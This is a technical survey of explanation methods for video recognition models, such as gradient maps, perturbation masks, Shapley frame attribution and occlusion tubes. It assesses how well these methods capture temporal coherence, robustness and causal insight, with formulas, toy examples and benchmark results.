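# Why explanation methods for video models fall short: temporal coherence, robustness and causal insight

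## How video classifiers are explained, and the three complaints

A video classifier is a model that takes a short clip and returns a label, such as "archery" or "opening a door". Some video models return a number instead, such as an estimate of how well a heart pumps. Explanation methods aim to show what in the clip led to the output. Researchers designed most of these methods for photographs and later extended them to video. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) described the available explanations as ill-adapted to video. *LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) criticized explanations for having poor coherence over time, lacking robustness and revealing too little about causes.

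### From frames to a label

The target model is the model whose prediction needs explaining. Its input is a four-dimensional block of numbers, F × H × W × C (frames, height, width and colour channels). Varshney and colleagues sample 16 frames per clip at 8 frames per second, so their target models work from two seconds of footage. At a common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, such an input contains about 2.4 million numbers.

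Video classifiers differ in how they combine frames. The simplest design runs an image network on every frame and pools the results, which discards the temporal information, as Hiley and colleagues note. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and updates a summary at each step. Long short-term memory (LSTM) cells help it retain information for longer.

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and measures how well each patch matches them. A 3D convolution extends the grid over several frames, so a single filter can respond to movement. Video transformers such as TimeSformer cut the frames into patches and combine them using attention weights, which the model computes separately for each clip. TimeSformer first combines each patch with those at the same position in other frames, then with the other patches in its own frame.

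### The datasets

Whether a model needs the order of the frames depends on the data. UCF101 has about 13,000 clips of 101 activities, and Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, observes that cues from a single frame are often enough to recognize the activity. For example, a still of a person drawing a bow is nearly enough to identify archery. Kinetics-400, a much larger collection of YouTube clips in 400 classes of human action, is used mostly for training and general benchmarking.

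Something-Something V2 differs in that its 174 classes describe what happens to an object, regardless of what the object is. Examples are "approaching something with your camera" and "bending something until it breaks". Reversing an "approaching" clip makes its label wrong, even though the frames are the same. A method that gives convincing explanations on UCF101 may therefore never have been tested on a prediction that depended on frame order, so results on Something-Something V2 deserve more weight when order is the issue.

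Two more specialised datasets also recur. EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person footage of people cooking, with 39,596 clips cut from 432 long recordings and separate labels for actions and objects. EchoNet-Dynamic contains ultrasound videos of hearts, each labelled with the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out in a beat. The target model for EchoNet-Dynamic predicts a number, so an explanation has to account for a value such as 35 per cent rather than a class.

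### Gradients and heat maps

An attribution gives each pixel, region or frame a score for its contribution to a prediction. Drawn as a heat map over the frames, it becomes a saliency map. One early way to get the scores was to ask how the class score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score $S_c$ of class $c$ near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function:

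$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of each entry of $w$ is the importance of that pixel. A large value means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. The method is fast because a single backward pass through the network gives the whole map, but the maps tend to be noisy.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, went to the last convolutional layer instead. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map, uses the averages as weights, adds up the maps and sets negative values to zero:

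$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it produces a map that highlights the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for the label "dog". But the maps are coarse. On the image networks of the time, they had 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretched to the size of the picture.

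Neither formula contains time. The usual ways to carry such methods to video are to apply them frame by frame and aggregate the maps, or, as *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) describes it, to extend them along the temporal axis. Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, did the latter early on, for 3D convolutional networks. They built on class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which takes its weights from the network's final layer. Let $a_{f,w,h,j}$ be the activation of channel $j$ at frame $f$ and position $(w,h)$, and $y_{i,j}$ the weight that links the channel to class $i$. Keeping only channels whose weight reaches a threshold $\tau$, the map amounts to

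$$\mathrm{tube}_i(f,w,h) = \sum_{j:\; y_{i,j}\ge\tau} y_{i,j}\, a_{f,w,h,j}$$

Interpolation then stretches the result to the clip's full size and length, so the bright region runs through the stack of frames like a tube. In a tai chi clip from UCF101, the tube was bright during a backstep and a left-hand movement, and dim during the front step between them. In a clip of stirring, a network with 2D convolutions showed activation in every frame, while a 3D network showed it only in frames with motion. These pictures are suggestive, but Stergiou and colleagues showed a handful of clips and ran no numerical test of whether the network relied on the bright regions.

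Grad-CAM is harder to apply to transformers because they lack the convolutional feature maps it relies on. Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, regard gradient maps as incompatible with transformers and use attention weights instead. Their view seems too strict, since *TraCE* (2026) extracts Grad-CAM maps from an inner layer of the transformer VideoMAE, though only for illustration.

### Masks

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes. Mask methods make large ones: they blur most of the input and look for the small part that the model needs in order to keep its prediction. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (blurred) to 1 (kept). Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, start from this search:

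$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m}\; \Phi_c(m\otimes x) \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \;-\; \beta\,\mathcal{S}(m)$$

Here $\Phi_c(m\otimes x)$ is the class score of the masked input, the middle term penalises every pixel kept, and $\mathcal{S}$ penalises ragged shapes. Without a smoothness requirement, the search tends to find pathological masks, which raise the score through the same weakness that adversarial attacks exploit. Fong and colleagues object that the three terms have no common unit, so each choice of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ yields a different mask and nobody can say which is right. They instead fix the area in advance, find the best smooth mask of that size, and report the smallest area at which the score stays above a chosen level.

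*Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to video by limiting the total area kept across the whole clip, so the search can keep a large area in one frame and none in the next. The masks also need to be smooth over time. Penalising differences between successive masks is easy, but it pushes the method towards the same mask in every frame and hides what changes. The paper instead groups the kept pixels into ellipsoids, using a kernel of 11 by 11 pixels and 7 frames. Some of the smoothness in the explanation therefore comes from the kernel, regardless of what the target model did. The paper tests the method on UCF101 and EPIC-Kitchens, and *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) adds Something-Something V2.

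### Credit for frames

A coarser question is how much each frame contributed. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, answer it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. The players are the frames $x_i$ of a clip $X$, and the reward is the class score $f_c$:

$$\phi_i^c=\sum_{X'\subseteq X\setminus\{x_i\}}\frac{(|X|-|X'|-1)!\;|X'|!}{|X|!}\,\Big[f_c(X'\cup\{x_i\})-f_c(X')\Big]$$

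The bracket is the change in score when frame $i$ joins a subset $X'$ of the other frames. The fraction weights the subsets so that every order of adding frames counts equally. The $\phi_i^c$ sum to the score for the full clip minus the score for no frames, and a frame can have a negative value if it lowers the score. Exact computation is slow because even 16 frames have 65,536 subsets.

This rule splits credit among near-duplicate frames, which can hide their importance. Suppose a class score is 0.1 with no frames, 0.6 with either of two almost identical frames, and 0.6 with both. Each frame gets 0.25, although either one alone raises the score by 0.5. With ten such frames, each would get only 0.05, and none would stand out. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) therefore groups neighbouring frames that the target model treats as interchangeable and gives the credit to one keyframe per group. Wijayasingha's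 work on sufficient frame subsets does not score individual frames. It searches for small sets of frames, each of which is enough to preserve the prediction.

Every version needs a way to handle missing frames, since most video models accept only a fixed number of frames. Price and Damen trained a family of models for different lengths and combined them. Wijayasingha objects that this explains the combination and not the original model, and repeats a neighbouring frame instead. Price and Damen had rejected repetition because duplicated frames can make an action classifier respond uncharacteristically. Both objections seem right, so both approaches have drawbacks.

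### Concepts and counterfactuals

Concept methods replace pixels with ideas that people have names for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect examples of a concept, say stripes, along with random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the activations they cause at some layer $l$. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, $v_C$, stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ to it is

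$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's activation for input $x$ and $h_k$ maps that activation to the class score. A positive value means that pushing the activation towards "stripes" raises the score for, say, zebra. The move to video can be quite mechanical here too. To obtain a video baseline, *TraCE* takes SALF-CBM, a model designed to classify images through spatial maps of concepts, adds a temporal axis to those maps and leaves the rest of the architecture alone.

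A counterfactual explanation is an altered input: a minimally changed, realistic version of the original that moves the prediction to a chosen target. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard formula. For an input $x$, a target output $y'$ and a distance $d$,

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

In practice, one solves for $x'$ and raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. This works well for a loan application, where the answer might be a higher income. For images, the same search easily produces an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible change that still flips the label. The 2017 article acknowledges that its method is related to adversarial perturbation and stresses that the altered input must come from a possible world as well as lie near the original.

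Realistic counterfactuals are harder to produce for video than for images, because a sequence of realistic frames can still show an impossible movement. *Back to the Feature* argues that counterfactual methods for images cannot generate temporally coherent videos. LD-ViCE, by Varshney and colleagues, uses a video diffusion model guided by the target model.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

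An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it reflects what the target model used. Hiley and colleagues repeat the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's warning that a map can highlight the salient object perfectly and still be unfaithful to the model.

Li and colleagues relied mainly on the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of a map falls inside, or within 7 pixels of, a box that annotators drew around the relevant person or object. If a classifier has learned to recognise "opening a door" from the hallway behind the door, a faithful map would highlight the hallway and score a miss, while a map that highlighted the hand would score a hit. Good scores therefore show agreement with annotators. They support a claim of faithfulness only if the model and the annotators use the same evidence, which is usually in doubt. Faithful explanations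 can also be too noisy to read.

### The three complaints

The first version of the LD-ViCE paper, dated 10 September 2025, said existing techniques suffer from "limited temporal coherence, insufficient robustness, and a lack of actionable causal insights". The revision that Varshney and colleagues submitted on 27 November 2025 drops robustness from the abstract, but its introduction still says that saliency maps lack "robustness to noise". The two works it cites there, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and Arun and colleagues (2021), tested saliency maps on still images, so they cannot show anything about coherence across frames. The complaints also motivate the paper's new method. They may still be right, but they need evidence from elsewhere, and each must be defined so that a test could contradict it.

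An attribution has *temporal coherence* if it follows the same evidence through the frames without unexplained jumps. One can measure how much the maps for neighbouring frames differ, preferably after correcting for the movement of objects. However, a map that never changes would score perfectly and explain nothing about time, while a faithful map should change abruptly if the target model relies on a single frame. Measurements across frames therefore need to be paired with a check on faithfulness, such as a removal test, which deletes the highest-ranked evidence and records how far the model's confidence falls. For a generated counterfactual video, coherence means that the motion is smooth and plausible, which does not guarantee that the video is a good explanation.

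An explanation is *robust* if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. To test this, researchers add noise or another small disturbance, confirm that the output has not changed, and compare the explanations before and after. Robustness is easy to confuse with robust accuracy, which is the target model's accuracy on inputs altered by an adversarial attack and does not involve explanations. The literature on still images also groups opposite failures together. Kim and colleagues list the finding that merely shifting all input values can change a saliency map significantly, which shows a lack of robustness. They also list Adebayo and colleagues' finding that a network with random weights can produce much the same map as a trained one, but that map lacks faithfulness and is, if anything, too stable.

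*Causal insight* is the vaguest of the three complaints. Varshney and colleagues argue that a saliency map may highlight an object without indicating whether adding, removing, resizing or recolouring it would change the outcome. On this reading, the complaint is about what causes the model's prediction, which researchers can test by altering the feature, holding the rest of the clip fixed, and running the target model again. The basic measure for counterfactual videos is the flip rate, the share of altered videos that the model assigns to the chosen class. Adversarial changes also flip labels, so a high rate means little unless the changes are visible and realistic.

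In a harder test, researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data (a cue that occurs with a label but doesn't define it), confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. The definition of a counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* requires no knowledge of causes in the world. A counterfactual video that raises a model's estimate of ejection fraction therefore shows what the model responds to, but doesn't establish what would help the patient's heart. Calling an explanation "actionable" adds the claim that someone who sees it can do something better as a result, which only studies with users can test.

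## What a saliency map cannot say about order and change

A saliency map gives a single number for each pixel, region or frame, and some of its weaknesses follow from that format alone. If two models rely on different things in a clip but receive the same map, a reader cannot use it to tell them apart, even if the numbers are accurate. Constructing small models is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to establish how often it matters in trained networks. Some of the lost information can be recovered, either because the method computed it and the display left it out, or because a few more runs of the model would supply it.

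### The order of the frames

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, point out that a clip of a person picking up an object and a clip of a person putting it down can contain the same frames in opposite orders. Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, had made the same observation about opening and closing a jar, and counted how often it arises. Of the 174 classes in Something-Something V2, 32 turn into another class in the dataset when the clip runs backwards, 34 keep their label, 28 become a believable action that the dataset has no label for, and 80 look unrealistic. *TT-VidT* (2026) lists several pairs of classes that turn into each other when reversed, among them "moving something towards the camera" and "moving something away from the camera".

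Video models can use the order of frames. A network that Price and Damen trained on forward clips tended to put reversed clips from the 32 classes into the opposite class. However, they also cite an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which shuffling the frames did not reduce a network's accuracy on UCF101 but clearly reduced it on Something-Something.

Now take a clip of two frames, A and then B, and a model that scores 1 if it sees A before B and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value has an equivalent form that is easier to work out by hand. Let the frames join one at a time, in every possible joining order $\pi$, and average the rise in the score when frame $i$ joins the set $P_i^{\pi}$ of frames already there:

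$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{x_i\}\big)-f\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model scores a clip 1 if it contains frame A followed by frame B, and 0 otherwise. A frame's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the frames can be added. Whichever frame is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Each frame also gets 1/2 if the model requires B before A and the clip is reversed, or if the model needs both frames but ignores their order.

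The joining order in the formula does not affect the order in which the model sees the frames. In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen keep the frames of each subsequence in their original order, so the method never runs the model on B followed by A. The first and third models behave identically on all of these runs, so no formula applied to the runs could distinguish them. Blurring or hiding regions has the same limitation because it also leaves the frames in order. A trained network may still produce a different map for a reversed clip because its internal activations differ, but a difference is not guaranteed, and a viewer could not conclude from it that A must come first.

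In an example from *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025), someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 points if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. Every subsequence in the original order scores zero, so every item has a Shapley value of zero, even though moving the bag to the front would raise the total to 9.

Their remedy is to run the model on rearranged sequences as well and give each item a separate score for each position. The slope of those scores against position shows whether the item would count for more if it came later. In the two-frame case, the model that requires A before B has a slope of −1/2 for A and +1/2 for B. The signs swap for the model that requires B before A, and both slopes are zero for the model that ignores order, so the slopes distinguish all three models.

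Hill and colleagues tested it on medical records, text and synthetic data. Video would be harder, because shuffling frames makes a clip that no camera could have recorded, and the response to such a clip may reveal little about how the model usually behaves. Reversing the whole clip disrupts it less because neighbouring frames stay together. Price and Damen showed people forward and reversed clips from 66 reversible Something-Something classes, and the results for only two classes fell outside the range expected if viewers had no preference. For reversible classes like these, adding a reversal test to any saliency map takes only one extra run of the model.

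### *Play Fair* and the credit for each frame

*Play Fair* was the first careful treatment of frame attribution, and it shows how much one score per frame can reveal despite this limit. Price and Damen worked mainly with the Temporal Relational Network (TRN), which compares frames in sequence. For contrast, they also used the Temporal Segment Network (TSN), which pools the scores of separate frames. Both networks extract features from each frame first, so only the small module that combines those features has to run again for each subsequence of frames.

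The method avoids running the model on every subsequence by starting from single frames, extending them one frame at a time, and keeping a random sample at each length. On 16-frame clips, sampling fewer than 19% of the subsequences gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact ones. For one 49-frame video, an exact calculation would have needed about $10^{14}$ model evaluations, while the approximation needed 49,000.

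In an eight-frame clip, four frames on average lowered TRN's score for the correct class, and the network kept its accuracy when Price and Damen discarded six of the eight in order of rank. Dropping the four lowest-ranked frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% when Grad-CAM chose the frames and 7% with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The ranking uses the true label, so it does not provide a way to build a better classifier, but the result is decent evidence that the Shapley scores tracked what TRN relied on more closely than the other two methods did.

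The methods also disagreed with one another, more for TRN than for TSN. The correlation between Shapley scores and Grad-CAM was 0.89 for TSN but 0.56 for TRN. One plausible reason is that credit is harder to divide among frames when a model uses them in combination than when it merely pools them, although two networks are too few to confirm this.

Some of the patterns make sense. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, since they rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. In a clip of a cupboard closing, the Shapley scores gave a better account of the action than Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, because they highlighted both the open door at the start and the frame in which it had just shut, while the other two methods highlighted only the open door. But the model could recognise a cupboard opening from the same two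 frames, and the scores do not show whether its prediction depended on "open" coming before "shut".

### Frames that can stand in for one another

Price and Damen name near-identical frames as a limitation of their method. These frames share the credit, so if any one of $k$ frames is enough for the prediction, each gets $1/k$ of it. The simpler leave-one-out method removes one frame from the full clip and records the drop in score. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that leave-one-out gives two interchangeable inputs a value of zero each, even though the prediction needs at least one of them.

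Both answers are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out shows that removing any single frame would not lower the score, while the Shapley values show that the frames together produced the whole score. *MinShap* (2026) makes the related point that an input can have a positive Shapley value while adding nothing once all the others are known. A small value doesn't necessarily mean that the model hardly used the input.

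In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) applied frame-level Shapley values to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating each frame and each word as a player. In the models with long inputs, the average frame had a far smaller value than the average word. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video.

They may be right, but low values for frames cannot by themselves establish that a model makes little use of the video, because redundancy among frames can produce the same numbers. Imagine a model that answers correctly if it has one key word and any one of $k$ interchangeable frames. Both the word and the video are necessary. The word completes the set unless it is added before all the frames, so its value is $k/(k+1)$, and the frames together share the remaining $1/(k+1)$. With 180 frames, the number Pollard and Wray gave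 to VideoLLaMA3, the whole video would get about 0.006 and the word 0.994. VideoLLaMA3 itself is clearly not like this, since its video as a whole contributed strongly.

Shapley values give "no insights on *synergies or redundancies*", as *shapiq* (2024), a paper on software for such calculations, puts it. Interaction scores address this by giving credit to groups of inputs. For a clip of just two frames, the score of the pair is

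$$I_{AB}=f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between frames is positive if they contribute more together than separately, and negative if their contributions overlap. For longer clips, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over subsets of the other frames. The table applies four kinds of score to five invented models, each of which outputs 1 for its clip and 0 for no frames. The position slope comes from Hill and colleagues.

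| What the model requires | Shapley values of A and B | Leave-one-out scores of A and B | Interaction of the pair | Position slopes of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | +1 | −1/2, +1/2 |
| B before A (on the reversed clip) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | +1 | +1/2, −1/2 |
| Both, in any order | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | +1 | 0, 0 |
| Either one | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither in particular: each adds 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0, 0 |

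The Shapley values are the same in every row. The interaction score separates joint need from redundancy and simple addition, but it cannot detect order, because it uses the same runs of the model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also observes that a negative interaction does not show whether two inputs substitute for each other or one switches the other off. In the "either one" row, the scores would be identical whether B substitutes for A or cancels A's effect and contributes a full point of its own.

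The number of frame pairs also grows quickly, from 120 for 16 frames to 16,110 for 180 frames. A list of sufficient frame subsets, as in Wijayasingha's work, can be easier to read, since "frame 3 alone or frame 9 alone" shows the redundancy directly.

### Where and when

So far each frame has had a single score. A saliency map scores every position in every frame, but it can be unclear whether a spot is bright because of where it is or when it appears. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that correctly recognises "put-down plate". Its model might recognise the plate and infer the action, or recognise the downward movement and infer the object. If the plate is in view only while it is moving down, both kinds of model can produce the same map, with the plate bright in the same few frames. They would still fail in different situations,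 since a hand covering the plate could defeat the first and someone lowering a pan could fool the second.

Part of the problem is how explanations are displayed. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, note that a 3D network's explanation is a solid block of values, which people view as a series of pictures. But the values also combine spatial and temporal evidence, so a better display would not be enough. To separate the two, they repeated each frame to fill a clip, explained that motionless clip, and subtracted the result from the original explanation. The remainder should be due to motion.

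In a video of a man doing pull-ups, the original explanation covered most of the scene. The subtraction left mainly his head and the core of his body, at the highest and lowest points of the exercise. The network did not recognise pull-ups in any of the four frozen frames examined. It predicted wall push-ups once, a golf swing once, and clean and jerk twice. So although the result looks convincing, the subtraction relies on clips that the network classified as other actions.

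A year later the same group criticised the method on similar grounds. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations built on frozen clips "cannot be trusted" because the model was not trained on such clips. The group's replacement, which needs no extra clips, measures how sharply the relevance at each position changes from frame to frame and keeps only the positions with large changes. They tested this filter on 1,010 UCF101 videos, measuring the share of highlighted positions where optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, also showed movement. The filter raised this share from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, reached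 47% without the filter.

This measure shows whether the highlighted things moved, not whether the model used their movement. For example, a classifier might recognise tennis purely from the look of the ball. Its relevance would follow the ball across the picture, so it would rise and fall sharply at every point along the path. The filter would keep those points and label them as motion, even though the classifier would do just as well with a photograph.

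Saha and colleagues approached the question through concepts instead. For the class "playing tennis", they cut out moving clips of players and rackets, made still versions by repeating single images, and measured how sensitive a video transformer was to each. In the final layer, the moving versions dominated. This suggests that the model used motion, but only for one class, and it doesn't show where in a particular clip the model did so. Vasu and colleagues address the question most directly, by splitting it in two and fitting one mask to pixels and another to frames. But the frame mask has only one value per frame, so it cannot show whether the plate had to go down or up.

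### Objects that move

A common test of what matters in a photograph is to slide a grey patch over it and see where the model's score falls. The test can be extended to video with a block that hides the same rectangle in several successive frames, but this works badly if the object moves. A small ball that travels 6 pixels per frame crosses a 16-pixel block in about three frames. In a 16-frame clip, the ball is still visible in the other 13, so the score may hardly fall, in which case the map will show the ball as unimportant. This is another example of the redundancy problem, caused here by the shape of the mask.

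Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, make the patch follow the object. For UCF101 clips of 112 by 112 pixels, they place 196 points on a regular grid in the first frame and centre a 16-pixel square on each. Optical flow then moves each point to its position in the next frame, and so on to the end, so the squares form a bent tube through the clip. Since a person covers many points that move together, the method merges each tube with the three whose movements resemble it most. It hides one merged tube $\hat\Omega_i$ at a time, runs the model $f$ on what remains of the video $V$, and combines the $N$ results:

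$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\hat\Omega_i\odot V)\,\hat\Omega_i$$

Here $\hat\Omega_i$ is 0 inside the hidden tube and 1 elsewhere. A position has a low value in $S$ if the score stays high when the method hides that position, and a high value if the score falls.

Uchiyama and colleagues evaluated the maps by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the model's confidence (deletion AUC, where lower is better), then doing the same while adding pixels (insertion AUC, where higher is better). Their overall score is insertion minus deletion. On UCF101, the moving tube scored 0.489 against the fixed block's 0.424 with the 3D network R3D, and 0.507 against 0.419 with R(2+1)D. The gain was smaller on Kinetics-700, at 0.282 against 0.261 for R3D. On Kinetics-400 with TimeSformer, the fixed block scored only 0.003. The moving tube scored 0.069, slightly below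 the 0.075 of SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. The tube was also faster than the fixed block on R3D, taking 0.7 seconds per map against 4.8.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of following the object. The fixed block covered about the same area of the picture but only half of the frames, whereas a tube can run through the whole clip, so some of the improvement may come from hiding things for longer. Merging the tubes raised the R3D score on UCF101 only from 0.482 to 0.489. The method takes its starting points from the first frame, so an object that enters later has no tube of its own. Because a tube hides both an object's appearance and its movement, the map does not show which of them the model used.

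Grad-CAM has a more basic difficulty with movement. Uchiyama and colleagues report that its map has a resolution of 1 × 4 × 4 on both R3D and R(2+1)D, meaning one step in time and a four-by-four grid in space. Software then enlarges these 16 numbers to cover 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, so each cell covers a square 28 pixels wide. Every frame receives the same map, which is therefore perfectly steady but cannot track movement. This happens because the layer that Grad-CAM uses has pooled away the time dimension, so an earlier layer or a different network may give a finer map.

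### What would have to change

A saliency map that picks out the right object at the right time still may not show which of the object's properties matters. Suppose two models are given a video of a hand moving down at 4 pixels per frame. One outputs the label "putting down" for any downward movement, and the other only for downward speeds between 3 and 5 pixels per frame. Hiding the hand removes the label in both cases, so an occlusion map doesn't distinguish the models. Doubling the hand's speed would, because only the second model's label would change.

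Saha and colleagues report a "playing tennis" clip for which Grad-CAM highlighted the court but not the players. They present this as a failure of the method, though the classifier may have relied on the court. In either case, a viewer cannot tell from the map whether the classifier would give the same label if the court were a different colour or if the players left.

Signs recover some of the missing information. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the score, but many displays show only the gradient's size. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and Price and Damen had to undo that step to compare Grad-CAM with their own signed scores. They also subtract each frame's score for a wrongly predicted class from its score for the true class, to find the frames that contributed to the mistake. In one clip of a rolling battery,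 the first frames supported the wrong label, "pulling something from left to right", while the frames in which the battery rolled supported the correct one.

The sign of a saliency score gives a direction of change for only one pixel or one frame. Turning a downward movement into an upward one requires many pixels to change together across many frames, and no list of separate scores describes that change. In the synthetic dataset in *Back to the Feature*, a single shape drifts up, down, left or right, and no frame on its own reveals the label. A saliency map can highlight the shape in every frame without showing how its path would have to differ for the label to change, whereas a counterfactual video can show the same shape moving up.

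## Measurements of whether explanations stay consistent from frame to frame

Critics who say that explanations lack temporal coherence usually point to heat maps in which the bright region jumps about between successive frames. Few studies have measured the problem. Two papers on making the maps smoother judged the results mainly by whether the bright region matched a box that annotators had drawn. The studies that compare neighbouring frames directly used image classifiers, deepfake detectors or models that outline the heart, so there is less evidence of the problem in action classifiers than the complaints suggest.

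### STEP: a penalty for scattered masks

STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation) is the mask method from Li and colleagues. Its plainer version, EP-3D, limits only the total area kept across the clip. STEP adds a penalty that pushes the kept pixels into ellipsoids:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(M)=\big\lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M * K)-r_{v'}\big\rVert^2$$

The ellipsoid $K$ slides across the mask $M$, and the method records the average mask value inside it at each position. It sorts these averages from highest to lowest and compares them with $r_{v'}$, a list of ones followed by zeros. The penalty is smallest when a few ellipsoids are full and the rest are empty. Isolated pixels and regions that flicker in alternate frames raise the penalty because they partly fill many ellipsoids. But each ellipsoid spans only 7 of the 16 frames, so a bright region can still appear, drift or vanish partway through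 the clip.

Li and colleagues did not measure how much the masks changed between frames. They relied on example pictures and the pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the annotated person or object. On 120 UCF101 clips with the 3D network R(2+1)D, the hit rate was 47.6% for EP-3D and 56.7% for STEP. With VGG16LSTM, which feeds image features into a recurrent network, STEP reached 52.7%, slightly below an ordinary blur across neighbouring frames (54.3%) and giving every frame the same area (53.2%). On kitchen objects, every method's hit rate was below 10%.

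In a second test, on timing, Li and colleagues joined part of an action clip to the background footage next to it and checked whether the highest-scoring frame came from the action. On R(2+1)D, it did in 34% of clips for EP-3D, 46% for the best blur and 47% for STEP. They noticed that EP-3D tended to favour the first and last frames of a clip. That looks like an artefact of the search, so smoothing probably did remove a real fault. They could not include Grad-CAM because, at their settings, it produced only two distinct maps for 16 frames on R(2+1)D.

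Even with the penalty, STEP's maps are not always steady. In a clip of someone pouring water, Vasu and colleagues found that STEP highlighted different regions in nearly every frame.

### F-EP and its consistency score

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, blamed the noise on the search itself, which accepts any pattern that raises the class score, including fine speckle. Their method, F-EP, filters each step of the search. It takes the gradient $\nabla M$, which gives the direction in which the mask should change, and uses a discrete cosine transform $\mathcal{H}$ to rewrite it as a sum of waves across height, width and time. A slow wave in time corresponds to a mask that changes gradually from frame to frame. F-EP keeps a share $r_l$ of the slowest waves and a share $r_h$ of the fastest, drops the rest, and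 transforms the result back:

$$G=\mathcal{H}(\nabla M),\qquad \nabla\tilde M=\mathcal{H}^{-1}(A\odot G)+\mathcal{H}^{-1}(B\odot G),\qquad M\leftarrow M+\varepsilon\,\nabla\tilde M$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are grids of ones and zeros that select the slow and fast waves, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Because the transform is linear, filtering every update has the same effect as filtering their sum, which is the mask. As with STEP, some of the smoothness therefore comes from a setting that the researcher chose. The fast waves are included to preserve edges and texture that the target model may need.

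Lin and colleagues argued that no existing score captured consistency in space and time, and proposed one:

$$\mathrm{STC}=\sum_{i,j,k}\mathbb{1}\big[\,O_{i,j,k}=1,\; M_{i,j,k}\ge\tau\,\big]$$

$O$ is 1 inside the annotated box and 0 outside, and $\tau$ is a brightness threshold. The formula counts the bright pixels inside the box, and the paper reports the result as a percentage. The table gives the scores on UCF101-24, the part of UCF101 with boxes around the actors. It also gives the target model's accuracy when the model receives only what the map keeps. TSM, the second target model, uses 2D filters and captures less of the motion than R(2+1)D.

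| Method | R(2+1)D: consistency score (%) | R(2+1)D: accuracy (%) | TSM: consistency score (%) | TSM: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.9 | 58.1 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
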